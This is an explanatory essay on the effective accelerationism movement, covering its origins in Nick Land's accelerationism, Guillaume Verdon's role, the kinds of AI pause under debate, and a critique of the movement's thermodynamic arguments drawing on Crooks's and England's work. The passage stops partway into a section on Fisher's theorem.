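# Effective accelerationism, its transhumanist motives and the AI pause debate

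## What is effective accelerationism, and what would an AI pause be?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters believe that technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, is the way to end poverty, disease and most other human problems, and that it should go as fast as possible. They trust competition in open markets to guide it and regard attempts to slow it down as dangerous in themselves.

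The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) combines "accelerationism" and "effective altruism". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines accelerationism as the view that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and modern technology is to intensify whatever drives them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines effective altruism as a community and a strand of moral philosophy concerned with doing the most good one can with the resources one has. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, but many have since turned to disasters that could end civilisation, with advanced AI high on the list. The founders of e/acc opposed this shift, and Nadia Asparouhova, in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), calls the name a jab at effective altruists.

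### How much a supporter has to believe

In its mildest form, e/acc is little more than opposition to regulation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator and has endorsed the movement, presents safety rules as a threat to small companies that cannot afford to comply, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate by the news agency AFP. Someone can agree with him without having any opinion about the future of intelligence in the universe. Asparouhova found that many of the technologists who took an interest in e/acc did not work on AI and were drawn to it as a defence of their industry against a decade of public suspicion.

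Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, wants much more than that, though his position on regulation is less absolute than his slogans. In an interview published in July 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said that AI may need some regulation, but that nothing now on offer has the right scope and it is best to have none until people understand how the technology works. He added that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. The founders also do not reject all safety work. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, has said that e/acc does not object to people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), which he prefers to call reliability engineering.

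At its far end, e/acc is about the place of humans in the future rather than policy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in Beff Jezos's newsletter in July 2022, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and says that some supporters consider themselves post-humanists. Posthumanism, as e/acc uses the word, is the view that intelligence and consciousness matter whatever they run on, so the future need not be biological or human. This is close to successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity, but a posthumanist can want machine minds to exist alongside people. The *Notes* lean towards successionism in saying that human civilisation would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it. Four years later, Verdon told Hsu that he wanted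 a symbiosis between people and machines, and also that humans who stay as they are will gradually become unfit and die out.

Outsiders easily mistake some related groups for e/acc. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes e/acc from the "tech right", which also dislikes regulation but argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. An accelerationist need not oppose every kind of restraint. Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

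### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. There is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which Texas Public Radio describes as AI that is more intelligent than humans in all domains. The difference matters for policy because a ban on superintelligence could leave many capable and useful systems legal.

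An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bristow and colleagues note that researchers on AI safety tend to mean extinction, while researchers on the social harms of AI also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. The loss of prospects deserves more attention than it gets in this debate, because it covers the outcome Verdon fears most. He described to Hsu a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, persuades the public that AI is too dangerous for ordinary people, and then rules through a "singleton", a single AI with no rival able to check it. He said he would rather die than let that happen. If such a regime could never be overthrown, it would be an existential catastrophe by effective altruists' own definition, even if it killed nobody.

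Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The intended beneficiary is usually a human who lives longer and thinks better. The *Notes* contrast this with e/acc's posthumanism, which does not require the beneficiary to be human.

Accelerationists use "doomer" as an insult for people who fear catastrophe from AI, and "decel" (short for decelerationist) for people who want AI slowed or just seem timid about technology. The New Atlantis reports that e/acc supporters imagine the typical decel as a comfortable employee of a large technology company. Both terms are imprecise. AFP's guide lists as doomers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most powerful AI.

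### Four things called a pause

In this debate, a pause is a deliberate halt, usually temporary, to training AI systems beyond some level of capability or computing power. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model until it performs well. A pause on training would not by itself switch off the systems people already use. The term covers at least four arrangements that differ in who stops, who else has to agree, and what happens to anyone who continues.

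The simplest kind of pause is voluntary: one company decides not to train its next model, or stops a training run, for as long as it sees fit. This requires no law and no one else's consent, and it can start immediately. But the company puts itself at a disadvantage, and because its rivals carry on, the technology as a whole may hardly slow down. It is also hard to see how an accelerationist could object on principle, since firms in a free market choose what to build.

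In a coordinated slowdown, several developers agree to stop together or to continue more slowly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which proposed a voluntary pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. According to Texas Public Radio, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown, a smaller step than stopping, in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Whether the companies stop or slow down, each has to believe that the others are keeping the agreement, because a company that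 secretly breaks it gets ahead of the rest.

A law capping training runs would take the decision away from companies, though a national law would bind only the country that passed it. The most natural cap is on the amount of computation used to train one model. Computation is convenient to regulate because large training runs need large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. AI also improves as developers find better algorithms, which a cap on computation would not prevent. According to the proposal, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor to keep the same assurance about the resulting models would shrink threefold every year. If that cluster had 9,000 chips today, the threshold would fall to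 3,000 in a year and 1,000 the year after. The proposal therefore restricts some AI research as well as hardware, which is much more intrusive than a cap on computation alone.

An international ban on superintelligence would go furthest. States would agree by treaty that nobody may build it, and would need a way to check each other's compliance. The proposed agreement calls for stopping early because no one can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a halt has to come before anyone trains that system. It leaves world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause on AI development until scientists have established clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a treaty with China. He and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, both called for restrictions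 on AI at a conference in September 2026, but their policies on China are nearly opposite. Bannon wants slower AI development, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI technology.

An argument against one kind of pause may not work against another. Verdon predicts that the United States and China would sign a deal to pause and then keep developing AI in secret, because there is too much to gain. If he is right, that is a serious problem for a treaty, but it has no bearing on whether a company should stop training a model that it cannot control. The objection that a pause hands the lead to less scrupulous rivals applies mainly to a pause by a single company or country. It is weaker against a treaty that can be enforced, though enforcement is far from certain.

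### Why the two subjects meet

Many people think both sides of this debate exaggerate how much AI will change. Some see AI as a "normal technology", powerful but not revolutionary, and many AI ethics researchers would rather discuss biased hiring software and surveillance than superintelligence. Accelerationists and the people they call doomers both expect AI to be revolutionary. John Greer, a documentary maker who took part in the Hsu interview, told Verdon that pessimists and optimists alike think AI is the most important technology there is and expect it to change everything, and Verdon did not dispute it. Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, makes the same point in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), which says that on a map of ideologies five feet square, e/acc and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics some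 three feet away.

The gap between the two camps is wider than the inch Torres describes. They may hope for much the same future, but they disagree about whether speed or delay is the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Fortune (2023), wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk, and that a pause might well become permanent in practice because investors who lose confidence are slow to return. Supporters of a pause reply that a cure delayed by ten years would still come, whereas extinction is irreversible.

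Both sides have a reasonable argument. If AI is going to cure diseases, a delay means that some people will die who could have been saved, but if it might kill everyone, moving too fast could lead to that outcome. Which argument is stronger depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much a pause would reduce that likelihood, and how much good faster progress would do, all of which are uncertain. It also depends on a moral question that more data cannot settle, which is whether the arrival of better minds could make up for the loss of humanity. Transhumanist and posthumanist convictions enter the debate through this question, because someone who thinks it could will see the worst case as less bad than nearly everyone else does, and so will have less reason to slow down.

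Some supporters plainly hold those convictions, but it is less clear how much they drive the movement. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled having had "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before e/acc existed. But he said that he and his friends bonded over their dislike of people who "seek to control our lives", which is an old political motive. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* shows both motives. Its author came to e/acc from the mailing lists of the extropians, the libertarian transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s. He says that the movement is really about everything they used to discuss there, including mind uploading and space expansion, and he also likes its radical libertarianism. Longer life may be another motive, though Verdon's view of it is unclear. He told his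 interviewers that he would "absolutely" upload his mind to a computer, but also that he has no need to live for ever.

AFP's guide notes that accelerationists "also make their fortunes" on the success of the technology they promote, and gives as examples Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. Verdon is developing a new kind of computing hardware for AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both effective accelerationism and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Accelerationists, in turn, accuse their opponents of fronting for large AI companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. The accusation has some merit, at least regarding incentives. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful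 and can encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

People with a stake in the outcome can still be right, so the motives of effective accelerationism's supporters don't settle whether a pause would be wise. They do affect what could change a supporter's mind. Someone who wants to live to 150 should welcome a pause if it improved their chances of doing so, but someone who mainly wants to keep governments from deciding what people may build would have no reason to welcome one, however much it improved those chances.

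## Where did the movement come from, and who joined it?

Accelerationism is about fifty years older than e/acc and began on the radical left. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued that capitalism dissolves the customs and taboos that governed what people in earlier societies wanted. Once there is a market for sex and food, for example, sex is no longer only for marriage, nor food only for survival. Deleuze and Guattari called this process "deterritorialisation", and thought capitalism never completes it because it redirects each freed desire into buying things. They suggested that revolutionaries who wanted to get past capitalism should perhaps go further into the world market instead of withdrawing from it, and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. Karl Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he said he would vote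 for free trade because it would bring the revolution sooner.

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, gave up on moving beyond capitalism. The philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book about Land, traces the change in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon. Around 1988, Land still hoped for an insurrection against capitalism. By 1993, he had decided that capitalism's technology would do more than any insurrection to destroy the belief that the universe revolves around human beings, because an artificial superintelligence would show that human thought is one limited kind among others. Alex Williams, a left-wing accelerationist, wrote in the art journal e-flux that Land had hijacked Deleuze and Guattari's scheme and drawn from it an "inhuman pro-capitalism".

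In 1995 Land and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, a collective that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, jungle music and the occult. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* calls the group a much darker British cousin of Californian extropianism. Land resigned, had a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and later moved to Shanghai. After 2000 he re-emerged as a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which rejects democracy and equality.

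The critic Benjamin Noys, not Land, named the idea accelerationism in 2010, as a criticism of theorists who wanted to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". The people he was criticising adopted the word anyway, and soon split. On the left, Williams and Nick Srnicek argued from 2013 that capitalism had become stagnant, and that socialists should take over its technology, especially automation, and use it to build something better. On the right, Land argued that democratic and egalitarian policies only delay the process, and that states run like companies would serve it better. In his short 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argued that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing, because capital already revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. If he is right, the left's plan to keep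 capitalism's technology and discard the market makes no sense.

By January 2023 this older scene had nearly died out. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, complained that a lively online discussion had "dried up completely" and left people arguing about whether anything could be saved from the far right. E/acc was then eight months old. It took the word "accelerationism" and several ideas from the older scene, but it did not grow out of it. When e/acc appeared, the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism was now just a buzzword.

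### What e/acc kept from Land

The most important idea e/acc took from Land is that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land treats markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, which he calls technocapital. Firms with better machines earn more and buy even better ones, so the system improves without anyone directing it. On this view, the process has been turning into artificial superintelligence all along. According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), Land has been occupied with the link between capitalism and artificial intelligence for three decades.

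Verdon told Hsu that a company is a mix of computers, people and processes, and that he would not call it a purely human intelligence. He argued that people already live alongside companies because prices and contracts give everyone a reason to cooperate and turn self-interest into "emergent altruism". He hopes the same incentives will lead people and machines to cooperate.

Verdon also uses Land's word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps make itself true by being believed. In the interview, he applied it to fear of AI, arguing that people who dwell on catastrophe make it more likely because they explore possibilities close to it. He compared this to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and lets one escape. Some safety research does risk such accidents, but engineers have also made flying safer by studying plane crashes.

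The movement also inherited a third idea, that nobody is really in charge. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", said Verdon, the movement's founder, who described himself as at peace with every path that intelligence might take. He still opposes people who want to stop progress because he thinks humans can choose how much needless suffering there is on the way, and he expects attempts at control to cause a great deal of it.

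E/acc mostly dropped Land's conclusion about people. His best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, dates to 1994. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes Lê as saying that Land finds this prospect joyous, though the line reads like despair, and thinks that all humans can contribute is to get out of the way. Land and Andreessen describe the same techno-capital machine, but Land does not think it works for anyone. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "works for us".

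Verdon, the founder, stands somewhere between the two and kept rather more of Land's thinking than Andreessen did. He wants people to share in the future, but he also told Hsu that there will be purely synthetic minds, "completely unanchored from humans", and did not seem troubled by it.

Supporters differ in how openly they acknowledge their debt to Land. In *Merchants of Death*, Ali Breland, a journalist who finds the movement intellectually hollow, traces its origins to Land and adds that its current proponents distance themselves from him. But Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes, and Land has expressed support for e/acc.

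### The violent ideology with the same name

"Accelerationism" is also the name of a terrorist doctrine, and many people know the word only in that sense. In August 2024 the head of Australia's security agency, ASIO, listed accelerationists among the country's terrorist threats and explained that he meant white supremacists who want society to collapse. They believe terrorist attacks will intensify racial conflict until the social order breaks, after which they can build a white ethnostate. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to accelerationism as a tactic.

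E/acc shares neither the terrorists' aim nor their method. Its supporters want technology companies to flourish, which would be very unlikely in a race war. Lê argues that the terrorists borrowed one idea from Land, that pushing modern society to breaking point brings on a great change, and used it to seek a return to tradition, whereas Land in the 1990s had no interest in preserving any human population. That is a fair defence of Land's early work, but his later writing discusses eugenics and what he called "hyper-racism", and many writers on the alt-right regard him as one of its inspirations.

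### The first months, May to July 2022

E/acc began almost as a joke. In May 2022, Beff Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism" and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted to The New Atlantis that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately silly or provocative post. Several users asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers".

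A newsletter appeared the same month under four pseudonyms: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular (also known as Swarthy) and @creatine_cycle. Accounts differ on how many founders there were. Lê credits only Beff Jezos and Bayeslord with coining the name, and those two spoke publicly the most afterwards. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* followed in July, setting out the movement's argument from physics.

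These dates come before the public argument about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody was yet marching or signing letters for a pause. The founders' complaint in 2022 was broader. They thought the technology world had become a monoculture, afraid of the future and ashamed of its own ambition. Beff Jezos's slogan against this mood was "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Degrowth is the view that rich economies should shrink for the sake of the environment, and it does not concern AI.

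### How it grew in 2023

ChatGPT gave the movement a topic to debate. On 11 March 2023, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, both still anonymous, argued about AI safety on the Moment of Zen podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). They discussed how e/acc differed from effective altruism, and one segment covered transhumanism. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for an AI pause.

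The letter gave e/acc supporters something definite to oppose, though it did not create the movement. The New Atlantis points out how unusual the letter was. Technologists had usually fought for the right to build and publish, as when the United States classed cryptographic code as a munition and programmers campaigned to share it across borders. But the first thousand people to sign this call to stop included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a further statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". People who already thought their industry had lost its nerve saw this as proof.

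The musician Grimes, a sympathiser who moves in the same circles, objected to the movement's tone. In a live Twitter discussion that March, she told the founders, "You are freaking people out". She warned that they were causing people at non-profits to panic and "agitate for government regulation", which e/acc aimed to prevent.

People joined by adding "e/acc" after their names on Twitter, as Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator did. Others who took an interest included Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the customer-service company Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official. Business Insider was reporting on the trend by late July. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right. This fits the founders' claim that the old political labels no longer mattered, though only people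 who came across the poll could answer it.

Nobody knows how many supporters there were. People could add the tag to their profiles without committing to anything, so the list of famous names is good evidence that e/acc was fashionable among founders and investors, but not that they shared Beff Jezos's views on machine minds. Andreessen went further than most in October 2023, when he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay praising markets and technology that named both Beff Jezos and Land among its patron saints. By then supporters were also meeting in person, at parties and hackathons in San Francisco.

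The following month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted him out and then lost their seats had links to effective altruism, so e/acc supporters celebrated his return as a victory over the people who wanted to slow AI down. However, the board had not given safety as its reason. The staff's threat to leave is also weak evidence about what they believed, because they had friends, jobs and a great deal of equity at stake whatever they thought of e/acc. The crisis certainly turned a quarrel inside the AI industry into front-page news.

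### The man behind Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes argued that naming him was in the public interest, and the next day Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his own name. Later that month he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, where, Fortune (2023) reported, he defended billionaires by comparing great wealth to "proof-of-stake voting". The phrase comes from cryptocurrency, where some systems give people who hold more coins more say in approving transactions.

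Verdon, a Canadian from Montreal, studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and quantum computing at the University of Waterloo. At Google he helped write TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for machine learning on quantum computers. He then worked at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company (not the social network), where he led work on quantum deep learning, according to the investor Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

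In 2022, the year of the first e/acc tweet, he and Trevor McCourt, who had worked with him on TensorFlow Quantum, founded Extropic, a company that is trying to build a new kind of chip for AI. An ordinary chip uses energy to keep every bit at a definite 0 or 1. Many AI models then need random choices, for instance to pick the next word from several likely ones, and the chip has to imitate randomness by calculation. Extropic wants to use bits that heat flips between 0 and 1, with odds that the designer can set, so that the hardware produces random samples directly. If that works at scale, some AI could use much less energy.

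By the time of the interview in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Extropic had raised about $14 million in early funding, a small sum for a chip company. Wired reported in 2025 that Verdon was still developing the probabilistic chips. Extropic is therefore far from rivaling Nvidia, and no one has shown that its approach can replace the chips the leading laboratories use.

The unmasking revealed that the anonymous champion of faster AI was starting a business that would profit from it. But Verdon had been a physicist for years before he had a chip to sell, and the thermodynamic style of the *Notes* is what one would expect from someone with his training.

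### Why Verdon says he started it

In 2026, Verdon told Hsu that he had founded e/acc as an "ideological counterbalance" to the fear of AI in the Bay Area, so that the two sides could later reach a synthesis. When he came there, he said, that fear was "the only ideology" and "every AI lab was a doomer lab". He recalled that OpenAI was mainly concerned with safety, Anthropic even more so, and Musk's company xAI did not yet exist.

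The dates do not quite fit. He put his arrival at "three and some change years ago", which most naturally means early 2023, several months after the first tweet. His account fits the growth of e/acc better than its founding, and he may have conflated the two. Lonsdale's podcast had earlier introduced e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to both the degrowth and the doomer movements. By 2026 the account no longer included degrowth, perhaps because people asked Verdon only about the dispute over AI.

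Verdon was also only half right about the Bay Area. The people there who worried about AI were a minority with unusual influence over a few important companies, not the ruling ideology he saw. Their concern was real, and the heads of the main laboratories signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. But the same laboratories were building more powerful models as fast as they could, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4, the model that the pause letter set as its limit. In the wider industry, according to The New Atlantis, AI safety had until late 2022 been a small research field that rich entrepreneurs supported much as a financier might support the arts.

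In a 2026 interview, he said that the time for synthesis had come. He was speaking at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley where, according to Hsu, founders and investors mix with many people who fear AI, and he offered to debate any of them one-on-one.

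## Does physics give a reason to accelerate?

Established physics gives people no reason to speed up technology. Physics limits what living things and machines can do with energy, but none of the results that e/acc's founders cite shows that nature favors whatever uses the most of it. Even if one did, people would still have to decide whether to act accordingly. The argument still matters because Verdon treats it as the movement's foundation. He told Hsu in 2026 that the laws of physics are "the only priors that are fundamental" (a prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence). He also said that the people he debates in Berkeley go wrong because they argue only in words.

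Verdon recalled writing the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with Bayeslord in his last two weeks of holiday before he founded Extropic. They introduced it as "quickly put together point-form notes", and parts of it are loose. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, the matter rearranges itself so that it captures and dissipates that energy better. The physicist Jeremy England named this "dissipative adaptation".
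2. Life began this way. Living things replicate because more copies turn more free energy into entropy, and evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to the useful ones, is a form of intelligence too.
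5. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, and these are futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, like the energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same from outside. When a car burns petrol, the free energy ends up as heat spread thinly through the air, where no engine can use it again, and total entropy rises. Physicists call this dissipation. The second law of thermodynamics is the rule that total entropy almost never goes down.

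### What the Crooks relation compares

The founders trace dissipative adaptation to a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks worked out how much likelier a process is than the same process run backwards:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

Here W is the work something outside puts into a system, and ΔF is the free energy the system gains. The difference is wasted work, which becomes heat. P_F(W) is the probability that the process takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reversed process gives that amount back. The unit kT is the temperature expressed as an energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

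Suppose a machine pulls a folded molecule open, which raises the molecule's free energy by 2 kT, and in one run the machine does 5 kT of work. The other 3 kT is wasted, which makes this run e³, or about 20, times as likely as a reversed run in which the molecule refolds and returns 5 kT to the machine. If the machine wastes 10 kT, the ratio is about 22,000. If it wastes nothing, the two runs are equally likely.

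For anything big enough to see, the ratio is enormous. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, uses the example of a billiard table. Without friction, a film of a shot would look just as plausible backwards. With friction, the ball stops because its energy has gone into warming the cloth, and the atoms of the cloth would all have to push the same way at once to send it back. A 170-gram ball moving at two metres per second loses about 8 × 10¹⁹ kT of energy when it stops, so the odds against its return are about e to the power of 8 × 10¹⁹.

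Physicists do not dispute any of this. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019), a review of the field, treats the logarithm of such a ratio as the entropy that the forward process produces. But the relation compares a process only with its own reverse, which is a problem for e/acc. An egg can break or hatch, for example. Crooks's result explains why neither event will run backwards, but which one happens depends on whether the egg is rolling off a table or sitting under a hen. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) similarly says of England's work that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a very different path from the same starting point.

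### England's bacterium

England first applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that a replicator must release when it makes a copy. In the form that he printed in 2013, the bound is:

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ)

Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy. The growth rate g is how often a replicator makes a copy, and δ is how often a copy falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from. When a replicator multiplies fast and rarely falls apart, its growth is very hard to reverse, and a process that is harder to reverse must produce more entropy.

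One of England's examples is a laboratory-made RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour. RNA has a half-life of about four years. From these two numbers, England calculated that each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, while the real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release at least 16. That is more than it can release, so a DNA version could not copy itself at that speed. England thought this fitted with older arguments that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

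For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, he needed the chance that a new cell turns back into food within one 20-minute division. Nobody can calculate this, so he estimated the chance that every bond holding the cell's proteins together breaks in that time, which he took to be more likely. Each bond lasts about 600 years, and a cell has about 1.6 billion of them. In the printed version, the estimated chance is e to the power of minus 67 billion. That sets a minimum of about 67 billion units of entropy for one division. A real bacterium produces about 330 billion, five times as much.

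England was impressed by how little heat this was. In the 2012 preprint, where his estimate of the minimum was higher, he found it remarkable that a cell which also has to cope with many other environments could copy itself so efficiently. The founders of e/acc drew nearly the opposite lesson, that turning free energy into entropy faster is "more optimal". The bound does not support them. It sets the minimum heat for a particular change, and a system can release far more than that and gain nothing, just as a car with a leaking tank uses more fuel without going further. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a commentary on England's paper, accordingly says only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

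Even the limited claim may be too strong. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's formula cannot connect heat with growth and decay in the way people usually suppose. The formula treats copying and falling apart as one process running in two directions, each at a fixed rate per replicator. If that were so, the minimum heat released in making one more copy would rise without limit, with the logarithm of the population, although the heat actually released is finite. Real bacteria die by processes other than division in reverse, at a rate of about five in every 10,000 per generation. If one uses that death rate for δ, the minimum falls to 7.6 kT, which is less than a cell gets from splitting a single molecule of ATP, its fuel. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory that England used and objects only to this application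 of it.

### From a bacterium to the universe

Dissipative adaptation is a broader idea than the bound. It can occur in a collection of molecules that can take several shapes, separated by energy barriers, when something outside keeps shaking them. Molecules in a shape that absorbs energy well from that particular shaking can gain enough to cross a barrier into another shape. If the energy then escapes as heat, they no longer have enough to get back. After many such one-way steps, the matter may end up in arrangements that look designed for the shaking. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England and his colleagues stressed that nothing in the system has to copy itself for this to happen.

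He also said that this does not always happen. In a 2015 article, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong essay, England gave the example of a goblet resonating with a sound. The most likely result is sometimes a pile of shards, which no longer absorb much energy from the sound. He wrote that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". Near equilibrium, a system can instead tend towards the state that produces the least entropy.

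England's equation for comparing two possible outcomes has four terms, and dissipation is in only part of it. Another term depends on how easily each outcome could reverse. The commenter, a mathematics student, points out that this term can outweigh the dissipation and that nobody can estimate it except in toy models. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial, though it cites a simulated chemical system in which England and two colleagues found elevated absorption of work. So the idea is respectable physics and may explain some things about the origin of life, but it is far from a law that predicts the emergence of stock exchanges.

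A stronger hypothesis, the principle of maximum entropy production, would suit e/acc better. It holds that systems far from equilibrium settle into states in which they produce entropy as fast as they can. Volk and Pauluis, in *It is not the entropy you produce, rather, how you produce it*, present this as a postulate with an outstanding challenge to meet. Lineweaver, in *Cosmological and Biological Reproducibility*, argues that the principle seems to hold only for structures that would appear again if the history of the universe were replayed, as stars and planets would. Whether it covers life depends on how repeatable evolution is. Lineweaver's caution carries some weight because he doesn't reject the general approach (another of his papers is called *Darwinian Evolution as a Product of the Second Law*). Since we know of only one technological civilisation, we can hardly test whether such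 civilisations are repeatable.

The LessWrong essay's best objection is that the founders' claim is about the whole universe, to which England's theory does not apply. The theory applies to a system that something outside keeps driving and that can lose heat to its surroundings, such as a pond in sunlight. As far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe to drive it or absorb its heat.

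Even if the universe did favour entropy, civilisations would add little to it, because nearly all the universe's entropy belongs to black holes and life contributes a negligible amount. In a comment, the essay's author imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and steers one black hole away from another to save an inhabited system. Preventing that one merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many billions of years.

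An accelerationist can reply that this misreads the aim, since the *Notes* describe civilisations that find free energy and convert it "to utility", and nobody in e/acc wants to build black holes. That is true, but an appeal to utility is no longer an argument from physics, because utility, unlike dissipation, is not a physical quantity. Fresh black asphalt turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly as a forest does, so ranking things by dissipation gives no reason to prefer the forest. The founders use "capture more free energy", "convert it to more entropy" and "utility" almost interchangeably, but their argument works only if all three increase together.

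The founders' argument about consciousness has the same gap. They say there is no need to worry that future machines will be clever but feel nothing, which would make a galaxy full of them worthless. Such "zombie" minds, they argue, would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against conscious ones. They give no calculation, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since consciousness does not appear in Crooks's equation or in England's. If feeling uses energy and adds nothing to performance, selection would work against it.

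### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In the founders' version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Fitness here means the average number of offspring, and variance measures how widely fitness differs between individuals. The founders use the theorem to defend variety in society, including free markets.

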